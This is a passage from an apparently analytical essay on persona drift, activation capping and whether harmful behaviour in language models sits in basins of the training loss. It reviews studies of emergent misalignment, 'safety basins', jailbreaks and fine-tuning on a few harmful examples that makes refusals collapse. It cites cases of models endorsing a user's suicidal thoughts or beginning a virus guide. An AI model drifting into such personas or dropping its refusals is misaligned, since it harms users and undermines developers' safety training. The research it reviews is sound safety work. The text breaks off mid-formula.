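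Distance from the Assistant only roughly predicts harm. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The model's position after the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

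The researchers also tried to prevent drift with *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position τ along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where h is the activation, v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it. Above τ nothing changes. In the two-number example with τ = 4, the activation (2, 1) is 1.8 short, so capping adds 1.8 × (0.8, 0.6) and gives (3.44, 2.08), which scores exactly 4.

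Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent across 1,100 role-play attacks ("roughly 50%" in Anthropic's summary of the work). Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose this setting from many because it did well on these same measures, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit. They also replayed several troubling conversations with capping. In one, Llama had originally endorsed a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, but with capping it treated them as signs of serious distress.

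Capping is a restoring force added from outside, and it would have little effect if the models' own layers already held them at the Assistant end. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default character. The models they tested were not the most advanced of their time, and none was using step-by-step reasoning.

### Leaving a basin or sliding

If the Assistant character lay in a basin, the effects of small pushes would wear off, but a large enough push would make the model jump to another state and stay there. If the model were only sliding along a line, it would stay wherever the last push left it.

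The averages that Lu and colleagues plot for each subject change gradually, and so do their individual examples of emotional conversations. The averages alone would be weak evidence of gradual change, because a hundred conversations with sudden jumps at different turns would also average out to a smooth curve.

Lu and colleagues also tried to predict the model's position from the user's latest message. The message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position.

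This doesn't rule out some influence from the earlier position, which was not among the predictors. The figure for movement could be low because successive messages are alike. Suppose the latest message completely determined the position, and positions in successive turns had a correlation of 0.8. The message would then explain only (1 − 0.8)/2, or 10 percent, of the variation in movement.

One of Lu and colleagues' conversations comes closer to testing whether a model returns to the Assistant after being pushed away. A prompt told Qwen to play a broker who trades in inside information, and its activations moved far from the Assistant end. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, the activations were back in the normal range, and Qwen, which until then had consistently given unethical information, refused a request for a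 fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor". But the ordinary questions themselves pushed the model towards the Assistant, so the example doesn't show that it would have returned without them.

*ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in 23 models from 10 organisations during long coding sessions, although Lu's models had stayed steady through 15 turns of conversation about coding. Some models drifted almost at once, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's manner, which suggests that the drifted state is not very stable.

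The default character may also return when an instruction disappears. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent with the persona "Paul" that, after an ordinary greeting, treated Paul as somebody else. The experiments keep the persona visible in the conversation and vary whether it also stays in the system-level instructions. If the default returns when the persona is removed from those instructions, that shows what the model does without the instruction, but not how well the default would resist attempts to change it.

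In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that conversations have "restoring forces" that keep drift near an equilibrium. They measured the difference, D, between a model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. They fitted the change in D from one turn to the next as a + bD and took a negative b as evidence of a restoring force. All six estimates of b were negative, and four were between −0.95 and −1.25.

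A fair die gives the same result, although nothing pulls its rolls back toward the average. The average roll is 3.5 whatever came before, so the expected change after a roll of D is 3.5 − D, and b is −1. Values near −1 are therefore expected if each turn's divergence varies independently around a fixed average. The most extreme estimate, −2.44, is inconsistent with settling at an equilibrium, since it implies that each deviation is followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction. These runs had only eight turns, and the reported rank correlations are consistent with fits to seven points. Dongre and colleagues do show that drift in following a task need not grow without limit, but they did not measure persona.

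A sudden jump wouldn't settle the matter either. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, and steered it at the same time. They modelled the log-odds that the model would answer in character as

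a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with results that had not been used in the fitting.

In this formula the log-odds change smoothly, but the behaviour can seem to flip. Raising the log-odds from −4 to −2 raises the probability of an in-character answer from 2 to 12 percent, while raising them from −2 to 2 raises it from 12 to 88 percent. The formula has no basin, and removing the steering brings the model back along the same curve. Evidence of a basin would be a model that stays in character after the steering is reduced to a strength too weak to have put it there. Bigelow and colleagues tested fixed sets of yes-or-no examples rather than free conversation, so they did not look for this effect.

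Taken together, the persona data look more like drift than escape from a deep basin. The latest message accounts for so much of the model's position that drift over a long conversation may come mainly from changes in the messages, rather than from earlier shifts accumulating.

### Tipping between two kinds of output

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, give a rival account in which real basins can form. They represent the conversation so far by a vector C, desirable output by B and undesirable output by D. The last two are averages of activations for six sample phrases each, such as variations on "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". If C·(D − B) is positive, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding, the model produces undesirable output immediately. If it is negative, desirable output comes first, and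 the model may tip after n* phrases:

n* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B)).

If C = (1, −4), B = (1, 0) and D = (2, 1), the original prompt contributes C·(D − B) = −3, which favours desirable output. Each desirable phrase then contributes B·(D − B) = +1 towards undesirable output, because B has a larger dot product with D than with itself. The exponential factor is 1 here, so three desirable phrases cancel the prompt's contribution and further ones favour undesirable output. If D were (0.5, 1) instead, each desirable phrase would make another more likely. Johnson and Huo call B a "stable attractor" in that case. If undesirable phrases also reinforce themselves, both kinds of output can be self-sustaining, and whichever gets ahead tends to stay ahead.

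Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models, from 124 million to 12 billion parameters, with three prompts: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. It correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases. They compare this with tossing a coin, a lenient standard because always guessing the more common outcome could also beat 50 percent. Three prompts are very few, and phrases containing "not" cause errors because they share most of their words with their opposites.

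Their largest dataset contains 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds of an undesirable reply rose with the share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation (odds ratio 4.7) and after an undesirable message from the user (2.7), but not detectably with the conversation's length. This fits a process in which a model's earlier output makes similar output more likely, but it would also fit conversations that differed from the start in subject or user. The analysis used labels on messages rather than activations, so it did not test the proposed geometry. Within conversations, the correlation between one reply's label and the next was only 0.09, which is more than chance would give but far less than would be expected if the model could not leave the state.

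### A steady character without a basin in the weights

The evidence for deep basins is weak, but correction by the layers and feedback through the text could still keep a character steady, and neither requires the weights to be at a minimum of the loss. Suppose a developer stops training halfway down a steep slope in the loss and releases the model. Another training step would change the weights, so they are not in a basin. But both mechanisms would still work, so the character could remain steady. A harmful default, such as the misaligned persona for which OpenAI's researchers have found an internal feature, could be steady for the same reasons.

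## What a harmful basin in weight space would have to be

A model's character can stay steady while its weights lie on a slope, so a steady harmful character does not show that the weights are in a basin. A test for a harmful basin has to distinguish the training loss L(θ) from a harm score H(θ), which measures how harmful the outputs of a model with weights θ are, for example by the share of its answers that a judge rates as misaligned. Training lowers L, and H does not enter the update rule unless developers include a measure of harm in the loss.

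"Harmful basin" may therefore mean a region where H stays high when the weights change a little, or a minimum of L where H happens to be high. Only a minimum of L brings training back to the same place.

### Where loss and harm come apart

Take a model with a single weight w and the harm score

H(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10w)).

This score, H, is close to zero when w is well below zero, and it is above 95 percent for every w greater than 0.3. A model at w = 1 is well inside a wide harmful region, and small changes to its weight hardly affect H. If the model then trains on the loss (w + 1)², whose only minimum is at −1, with a learning rate of 0.1, H falls to 3 percent in five steps, so the width of the harmful region does not keep the model there.

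Training can also return a model to a very narrow harmful region. If H were high only within 0.01 of w = 1, almost any disturbance to the weights would make the model harmless. But if L had a minimum at w = 1, further training would bring the harm back each time.

Something similar happens in real models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When they scored finished answers as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe, the scores stayed flat up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. Scores based on the probabilities of the text changed smoothly. Part of the reason may be that probabilities can shift without changing the answer. If the probability of a refusal falls from 99 to 70 percent, a model that always picks the most likely continuation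 still refuses, although −log p rises from 0.01 to 0.36. Chen and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation, because models in the flat region often worded their answers differently and still got them right. Either way, H can be flat where L slopes. The "safety basins" that researchers have measured around aligned models are flat regions in a harm score, so they are not evidence of minima of the loss.

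### Two minima with a hump between them

The simplest loss with a harmful minimum is

L(w) = (w² − 1)²,

which is four times the loss that Farid uses to illustrate training. The minima are again at −1 and 1, and the hump between them now has height 1. With the harm score above, the model at −1 is harmless and the model at 1 is harmful, and both fit the data perfectly.

The slope of L is 4w(w² − 1), which is −1.5 at w = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.65, and the loss falls from 0.56 to 0.33. Later steps bring the weight closer to 1. If the weight starts on the other side of the hump, it approaches −1 instead.

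People who worry about harmful basins have this picture in mind. If someone pushes a harmful model from 1 to 0.3, it returns to 1 when training resumes, because gradient descent with small steps does not climb the hump at 0. If the push takes it past 0, training moves it to −1, where it is harmless and the same hump keeps further training from returning it to 1.

### New data can remove a minimum

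Suppose a developer adds data that harmless weights fit better, and that these data tilt the loss:

L(w) = (w² − 1)² + a·w.

A positive a pushes the weight towards the harmless side. The slope of the loss is zero where 4w − 4w³ = a. For positive w, the left side peaks at 8/(3√3), or about 1.54, when w ≈ 0.58. While a is below 1.54, a harmful minimum remains, but it shifts and becomes shallower as a increases. At a = 1 it lies at w ≈ 0.84, and the loss has to rise by only 0.20 for the weight to leave it, compared with 1 when a = 0. Once a passes 1.54, the harmful minimum disappears and gradient descent leads to the harmless side from any starting point.

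Just past that threshold, the loss is still nearly flat around w = 0.58. Farid describes how a process slows down near the "ghost" of a minimum that has just disappeared, and cites work that attributes long training plateaus in some networks to such ghosts. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight starting at 1 needs more than a hundred steps to get past 0 when a = 1.55, but six when a = 3. A developer who stopped the slower run after fifty steps would find the model still harmful and might wrongly conclude that it was stuck.

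The model at w = 1 gives the same answers whatever the value of a, but it is at a harmful minimum for one set of data and on a slope for another. A basin is therefore a property of the loss, not of the model. The tilt may understate how much a correction changes the loss, because it keeps the old data in the mix. Fine-tuning often uses only new data, in which case the old minimum is no longer part of the landscape.

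### A way round the hump

With one weight, the only way from 1 to −1 leads over the hump. Adding a second weight, v, can change that:

L(w, v) = (w² + v² − 1)².

Let (1, 0) be the harmful model and (−1, 0) the harmless one. The straight line between them passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1. But the loss is zero everywhere on the circle w² + v² = 1, so the weights can move around the circle from the harmful model to the harmless one, with H falling from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero while L does not change.

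This loss holds the harmful model in place in only one direction. Training brings the model back if someone pushes it outward to (1.1, 0), but not if someone pushes it along the circle to (0.8, 0.6), where it stays.

With two weights, the tilt a·w removes the harmful minimum for any positive a, whereas with one weight the minimum survived until a reached 1.54. The minimum on the circle becomes a *saddle*, a level point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Here, changing w raises the loss and changing v lowers it. A model can still take a long time to leave the saddle. With a = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, a model that starts beside it at v = 0.01 needs more than 500 steps to get halfway round to the harmless side.

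### Measuring a barrier

Researchers usually measure the barrier between two models, with weights θ_A and θ_B, along the straight line between them:

B = max L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)],

where the maximum is over all λ from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, for example, every weight is the average of the two models' weights. *Linear mode connectivity* means that two models have similar, low losses and that B is close to zero. (A "mode" here is a well-trained setting of the weights.) Plain *mode connectivity* requires only that some path of low loss exists, and the path may curve. The harmful and harmless models on the circle are therefore connected, but not linearly.

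Some papers define B differently. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, compare the loss at each point with a weighted average of the two end losses, where the nearer end counts for more. The two definitions agree when both ends have the same loss, but neither gives the climb that a harmful model would face when the ends differ. In the one-weight example with a = 1, B is 1.19 by the formula above and 0.93 by the definition in Theus and colleagues, yet the harmful model has to climb only 0.20. For the question of whether a harmful model can leave, the relevant height is

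min over all paths of (highest loss on the path) − L(θ_harmful).

Nobody can check every path through billions of dimensions, but any known path shows that the barrier is no higher than that path's highest point. A hump on the straight line is weak evidence of a barrier, because another path may go around it, as in the circle example.

### Barriers in real networks

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, partly trained image classifiers, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies with the data in different random orders. They measured the error rate along the straight line between the weights of the finished copies. When the copies were made at the very start of training, the error rate for all but the smallest network rose to the level of random guessing in the middle of the line. This barrier disappeared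 when the copies were made later, after 3 percent of training for the small ResNet-20 and 20 percent for the larger ResNet-50. To check whether the later copies connected only because they had less time to diverge, the researchers gave copies of ResNet-20 and another network a full-length training run after the split, and it made no difference.

Two versions of a chatbot fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share far more than a fifth of their training. This result therefore makes a low barrier between them plausible, even if one is harmful and the other harmless. It doesn't establish that the barrier is low, because the copies in the experiment trained on the same data for the same task.

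Models that train separately from the start usually have a large barrier on the straight line, but much of it can come from the way their parts are arranged. Consider a tiny network with two units that computes

f(x) = c₁·relu(b₁x) + c₂·relu(b₂x),

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With b = (1, −1) and c = (1, −1), the output is exactly x. Exchanging the two units gives b = (−1, 1) and c = (−1, 1), and the output is still x. But halfway between these settings every weight is 0, and so is the output. Two identical functions have a barrier between them only because their units are in a different order, and it vanishes when someone swaps the units of one network back.

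Transformers also allow other changes that leave the output the same, such as rotating the internal vectors and adjusting all the layers to match. Theus and colleagues searched for such changes that lower the barrier between separately trained models. Li and Shen (2026) did the same for much larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*.

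| Pair of separately trained models | Barrier before realignment | Barrier after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers | 1.69 | 0.00 | Theus and colleagues |
| Small GPT-2 models, 6 layers | 4.35 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Two 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on different text | 7.50 | 0.55 | Li and Shen |
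| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 3.74 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 8.10 | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

In the language models, a barrier of 0.18 means that the typical probability of the correct next token is about 1.2 times lower at the worst point than at the ends. The OLMo models' barrier of 1.53 makes it 4.6 times lower, which is still a substantial drop. Li and Shen also learned the realignment on text from WikiText, the same collection they used to measure the barrier, and a barrier that is low on one dataset can be high on another. The merged models did much worse than the originals on other tasks. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia models, the score on a set of science questions fell from 83.9 to 64.4 percent.

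The result is still relevant to a harmful model when the path requires realignment. A realigned harmless model computes the same function as before, so it is just as harmless, and a low path to it leads out of the harmful basin. Li and Shen adjust both models in a pair, but they prove that adjusting only one could give an equivalent path, so the path could start from the harmful model's original weights.

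Two models can often be connected by a curved path of low loss even when the loss rises along the straight line between them. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained GPT-2 models with two different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Straight lines between the models crossed a substantial loss barrier, but the loss stayed low along a curved path. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, built curved paths between separately trained image generators, and between models that match images with text. Their method moves a few layers at a time towards the other model, then trains briefly to bring the loss back down, though some layers stopped a little short of the other model's weights.

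Small networks can have truly separate minima. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network in which two optimizers reach perfect solutions with a provable barrier between them. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) found that large barriers remained between image classifiers of ordinary width even after their units were matched, whereas much wider classifiers connected well.

These results make a completely enclosed harmful minimum in a large model less likely than the one-weight picture suggests. But the models in each pair did the same task, and none of these studies compared a harmful model with a harmless one. Training also won't necessarily follow a low-loss path just because one exists. On the circle, nothing pushes the harmful model to the other side until new data make the loss slope that way.

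### Saddles, flat directions and unfinished training

At a local minimum, the loss does not fall in any direction. Farid cites a finding that high-dimensional loss landscapes have far more saddles than local minima. If a coin toss decided whether the loss curved up or down in each of twenty directions, fewer than one level point in a million would be a minimum. This is only a rough intuition, because real curvatures are not set by coin tosses, but it explains why a harmful model whose training has stalled could be near a saddle rather than a minimum.

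Large networks also have many *flat directions*, along which the weights can change without changing the loss. In the two-unit network above, doubling b₁ and halving c₁ leaves the output unchanged. Yao and colleagues connect this redundancy to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics in which the best settings of a network can form continuous families instead of isolated points. A harmful model might therefore lie in a long valley, with some parts less harmful than others.

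Training may also end before it reaches any minimum. Developers often decide in advance how much data to use and lower the learning rate on a schedule. The Pythia models, for instance, each trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Suppose the learning rate in the one-weight example without a tilt starts at 0.1 and halves after every step. A weight that starts at 0.5 will stop near 0.79, where the slope is still about −1.2.

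Such a model is in the harmful minimum's basin of attraction but not yet at the minimum, since more training at a steady rate would take it to 1. Training can also stop when a model is harmful but in the basin of a harmless minimum. If H were high for every w above −0.5, a model at −0.3 would be harmful, yet further training on the same data would take it to −1.

### Restoring force and neglect

A harmful behaviour may survive further training because the loss pushes the weights back whenever they move away from the values that produce it (persistence by *restoring force*). It may also survive because the new data neither strengthen nor weaken it (persistence by *neglect*).

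For a small step of gradient descent, the difference is visible in the change in harm:

ΔH ≈ −η ∇L·∇H.

The last factor, ∇H, is the direction in which harm rises fastest. The step reduces harm when ∇L·∇H is positive and increases it when ∇L·∇H is negative. Under neglect, this product stays near zero. With a restoring force, it becomes negative after a disturbance makes the model less harmful, so training makes the model more harmful again.

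Suppose harm depends only on w, as before, and the new loss is (v − 2)². Training moves a harmful model that starts at w = 1 and v = 0 to v = 2, but w stays at 1 because the loss does not depend on it. If someone changes w to 0.2, it stays at 0.2. This might be what happens when a developer fine-tunes a harmful chatbot on arithmetic and finds it as harmful as before. The hostile character in Nardo's argument would also persist because training does not act against it, since it earns the same rewards as the sincere one.

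Nothing protects neglected behaviour from slow drift. If each step changes a neglected weight by 0.001 in a random direction, the weight will typically be 0.1 from its starting value after 10,000 steps and 1 away after a million. Many optimizers also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removes 0.003 percent per step, a neglected weight halves in about 23,000 steps. A restoring force can counteract both the random drift and the decay.

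The difference matters most for correction. If a behaviour persists only because training has neglected it, even weak training against it can start to change it. If a restoring force maintains the behaviour, that training has to be strong enough to remove the minimum or move the weights out of it.

*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful or faulty examples. Experiments on it show a push toward harmful behaviour while the harmful data are present. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports experiments that include fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. In most of the paper's runs, misaligned answers to other questions became more common as the loss on the training data fell. These results don't show whether a restoring force remains once the data change.

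### Four tests

In the *perturbation test*, researchers make small random changes to a harmful model's weights and measure H again. The test uses no loss or training process, so it can show only that a harmful region has some width. Even that width may be misleading, because in a model with 7 billion weights, a random change typically has only about 1/84,000 of its length along any one chosen direction, so it barely moves the weights in a direction that matters. Chen and colleagues found that their models tolerated random changes, but a change of the same size in the worst direction destroyed their abilities. A harmful model could likewise stay harmful after large random changes and still be easy to correct.

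The *barrier test* is a search for a path from the harmful weights to harmless weights that fit the data equally well. It depends on the choice of data and loss, but not on an optimizer or learning rate. If the loss never rises along some path, there is no barrier for that loss, but failing to find such a path is only weak evidence of a barrier. The harmless weights must fit equally well because, if the data reward harm, every harmless model has a higher loss and any path to one trivially rises. For emergent misalignment, a suitable comparison might be a model that gives bad advice only on the subject it was trained on, although whether this narrow solution is as stable as the general one is a separate question. The runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reached similar results under different learning schedules, and the paper leaves open whether they ended in one minimum or in several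 that all cause misalignment. Measuring the barriers between the runs' final weights would help settle this.

In the *return test*, researchers push the weights far enough to lower H and then resume training. They have to specify the whole training process, including the data, loss, optimizer and learning rate. If H rises again, that is direct evidence of a restoring force against that push under that process. Researchers should also train a harmless model the same way as a control. If it becomes harmful too, the data produce harm from any starting point, and the remedy is to remove them. It would be worrying if the original model became harmful again during training on neutral or corrective data that left the control harmless. Even if H stays low after one push, there could still be a restoring force against smaller pushes or pushes in other directions.

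The *history test* compares a model that was once misaligned with one that never was, after both have gone through identical further training. A lasting difference shows that the earlier misalignment still affects the model, but not why the effect persists. The test requires particular care in measuring harm. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length.

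The toy models show how the tests can disagree. In each row below, the harmful model starts at w = 1 and the harmless one at w = −1, and both train on the loss in the first column. If a row includes v, v starts at 0.

| Loss in further training | Harm survives small random changes | Barrier on every path | Returns after a small push | Past still makes a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w² − 1)² | yes | yes, height 1 | yes | yes |
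| (w² − 1)² + 2w | yes | no | no | no |
| (w² + v² − 1)² | yes | no | only if the push is off the circle | yes |
| (v − 2)² | yes | no | no | yes |

All four harmful models stay harmful after the random changes, including the one that training soon makes harmless. The history test gives the same result for the true minimum in the first row and the neglected weight in the last row. Distinguishing the two requires the barrier test or the return test, run with the loss that developers would use to correct the model.

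## Basins measured around aligned models

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced a version of the perturbation test for *aligned* models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, they plotted harm instead of training loss and found a region around each model where random changes to the weights leave its refusals intact. They named this region the "safety basin".

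### Harm along a random line

The measurement starts with the aligned weights θ and a random number for every weight. Together these numbers form a direction d. Peng and colleagues rescale d so that its part in each layer is as long as that layer's own list of weights. They then move the model a distance α along it:

θ(α) = θ + α·d.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, (3, 4), and the random direction is (0.6, −0.8). Rescaling the direction to the weights' length of 5 gives (3, −4), and at α = 0.1 the layer's weights become (3.3, 3.6). An α of 0.1 therefore means a change one-tenth as long as the weights.

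At each α, the researchers give the altered model 80 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and search its answers for standard refusal phrases. They count any answer without such a phrase as obeying the request. The *attack success rate*, S(α), is the percentage of requests obeyed, although each "attack" is only a direct request.

Peng and colleagues summarise the curve in a score called VISAGE, the average of 100 − S(α) for α between −0.5 and 0.5, excluding any point where S(α) is 100. They average the result over three random directions. The table gives attack success rates for two invented models at eleven points. The rates are symmetrical around the aligned weights.

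| Distance from the aligned weights | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For model A, seven points count: five with a margin of 100 and two with a margin of 80. Its VISAGE score is 660/7, or about 94. Model B has three points that count, all with a margin of 100, so it scores 100 despite its narrower basin. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave measures of width to later work. The cut-off at 100 also makes the score sensitive to small changes. If model A's four outermost points were at 99 instead of 100, they would count, and its score would fall to about 60.

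### A flat floor with a steep edge

Peng and colleagues tested chat versions of LLaMA2 7B, LLaMA3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. With their weights unchanged, the models obeyed between 0.2 and 2.5 percent of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. When the weights were moved in random directions, the rate stayed about as low up to a certain distance, then rose almost all at once. The pattern was similar with a second set of harmful requests and when another language model judged the answers. LLaMA2 13B had a wider basin than LLaMA2 7B.

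The high rates far from the aligned weights are partly an artefact of the method, which counts any output without a refusal phrase as obeying. Beyond a distance of about 0.4, LLaMA2 no longer wrote fluently, and at 0.5 it produced strings of unrelated words, which the method counts as obeying. But at α = −0.25, closer to the aligned weights, the model wrote fluently and began a guide to spreading computer viruses. It still refused that request at α = 0.25, the same distance in the opposite direction.

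The researchers also measured harm along the line from the LLaMA2 base model to its chat version, instead of along a random direction. The chat model obeyed far fewer harmful requests than the base model, as expected, but the researchers were surprised to find a flat region around it on this line too. They had thought that safety might drop sharply near the aligned model, because fine-tuning breaks refusals so easily. The base model's rate is less certain, because it sometimes repeated the chat model's system prompt when given it, and the detector counted the repeated text as a refusal. The researchers plotted harm along this line and not loss, so the results don't show whether a loss barrier separates the two models.

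The basin also depends on the prompt, even when the weights stay the same. An early version of Mistral 7B had a VISAGE score of 74 with its usual system prompt, 21 without one and 86 with LLaMA2's prompt, which explicitly asks for safe answers. Without a system prompt, Vicuna's weights were at a local peak of harm, so some small random changes made the model refuse more often.

Peng and colleagues found a similar result with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. LLaMA2 obeyed four of the six they tried, but slight changes to its weights could make many of the jailbreaks fail. Six prompts is a very small sample, but it shows that a model's refusals of plain requests can survive a wide range of weight changes while its harmful responses to other prompts survive only a narrow range.

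### Basins for other abilities

Chen and colleagues showed in noise experiments that task scores can be flat where probabilities change smoothly. They measured basins for safety, general knowledge, mathematics and coding. In their account, pretraining creates a wide "basic capability" basin, and later tuning adds narrower basins for specific abilities. In the Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was as wide as the basic one, while the coding basin was narrower. Mistral's safety basin was much narrower than its basic one, which suggests that its refusals are easier to lose.

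The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the random change to each weight. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.88 on coding without noise, 0.80 at σ = 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had almost no basin. The basins of the 32-billion-parameter model were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-parameter model.

The claim about which stage of training creates which basin is partly an inference. Chen and colleagues tested only chat versions of these models, because base models could not hold the conversations that the tests required. They followed one small GPT-2 model through pretraining and saw its basin widen, but they did not track any model through both pretraining and safety training.

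Peng and colleagues found that general knowledge scores changed gradually and argued that the basin shape was specific to safety. Chen and colleagues attribute the gradual change to the scoring method, because they believe the earlier study used answer probabilities.

Every ability that Chen and colleagues tested collapsed at the smallest step they plotted in the worst direction. They offer the familiar explanation that a space with billions of dimensions can contain a few very bad directions even if nearly all are harmless.

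### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any fine-tuning can reduce a score. Let p be the model's average score, between 0 and 1, when random noise of size σ is added to its weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance |Δθ|, then

p(after) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(before)) − |Δθ|/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The theorem holds for every direction, including the worst one, and does not require the fine-tuning data to be harmless.

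With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, roughly the values for Qwen 2.5 7B's safety, the guaranteed score is 0.61 after the weights move by 0.003, 0.24 after 0.006, and 0.02 after 0.01. The shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues list moved the weights by 0.071, where the guaranteed score is practically zero. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning goes well beyond the guaranteed region.

The guarantee applies to an average over many noisy copies of the model, so a particular set of fine-tuned weights could do much worse. To use it, a developer would have to add noise to the fine-tuned model before running it. Chen and colleagues believe that harmless fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise, because its purpose is to improve the model. Their experiments give this conjecture some support, but the theorem does not prove it.

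### Why fine-tuning gets out so easily

Random noise with σ = 0.003 moves a model with 7 billion weights a total distance of about 251, compared with 0.071 for a fine-tuning run. But along any one direction chosen in advance, the noise typically moves the model by only 0.003. The fine-tuning run moves the model about 24 times as far in its own direction as the noise typically does.

The run that gave the value 0.071 used AdvBench data. Chen and colleagues report that ten steps of harmful fine-tuning on AdvBench made Qwen's refusals collapse but left its other abilities intact. They do not say whether this was the same run.

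Picturing the basin as a ball is misleading, because a short distance from the aligned model doesn't show that the weights are in a safe region. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B lies 26 from the chat version, so a ball of radius 251 around the aligned model contains the model from before its alignment. Chen and colleagues nevertheless infer that common fine-tuning runs stay inside the basin because the distances are mostly below 251.

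Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 on ten harmful examples, and the share of AdvBench requests it obeyed rose from 0.2 to 85 percent. For Vicuna, the share rose from 2.5 to 89 percent. When they fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples together with 100 safe ones, both models obeyed about 1 percent of requests or less.

The study explains these results by saying that harmful data "drag" a model out of its safety basin. This is true by definition, since the basin is the region where the model refuses harmful requests. The explanation would be more informative if the basin around a model predicted how well the model resists fine-tuning. LLaMA2 had a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna and resisted fine-tuning slightly better, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence, especially as the study gives Vicuna's score as 73 in one table and 77 in another.

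### Wide and narrow directions

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions in weight space that matter more than random ones. The *alignment direction* runs from a base model's weights to those of its aligned version, the same kind of line that Peng and colleagues followed for LLaMA2. The *harmful direction* is the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights. The table shows how far, on a relative scale, the weights of three models could move along each direction before the models became unsafe.

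| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a "narrow safety basin" and claim that changes at right angles to the alignment direction quickly destroy safety. That claim is too general, because their own measurements show that random directions are also almost at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found wide basins along random directions. The basin is narrow along the harmful direction because training on harmful answers selects a direction that makes such answers more likely.

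Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast with the insecure code that researchers have used to produce emergent misalignment. They computed the directions in which training on this code and on secure code would push the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B. The model stopped refusing harmful requests much sooner along the insecure direction, while its general knowledge held up equally well along both. This is consistent with a model becoming harmful while staying capable. But they measured refusals of harmful requests, and emergent misalignment also appears in answers to ordinary questions.

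### Preserving and restoring safety

Yang and colleagues used the alignment direction to protect models during fine-tuning. They added a penalty to the loss:

L = L(task) + λ|Δθ⊥|²,

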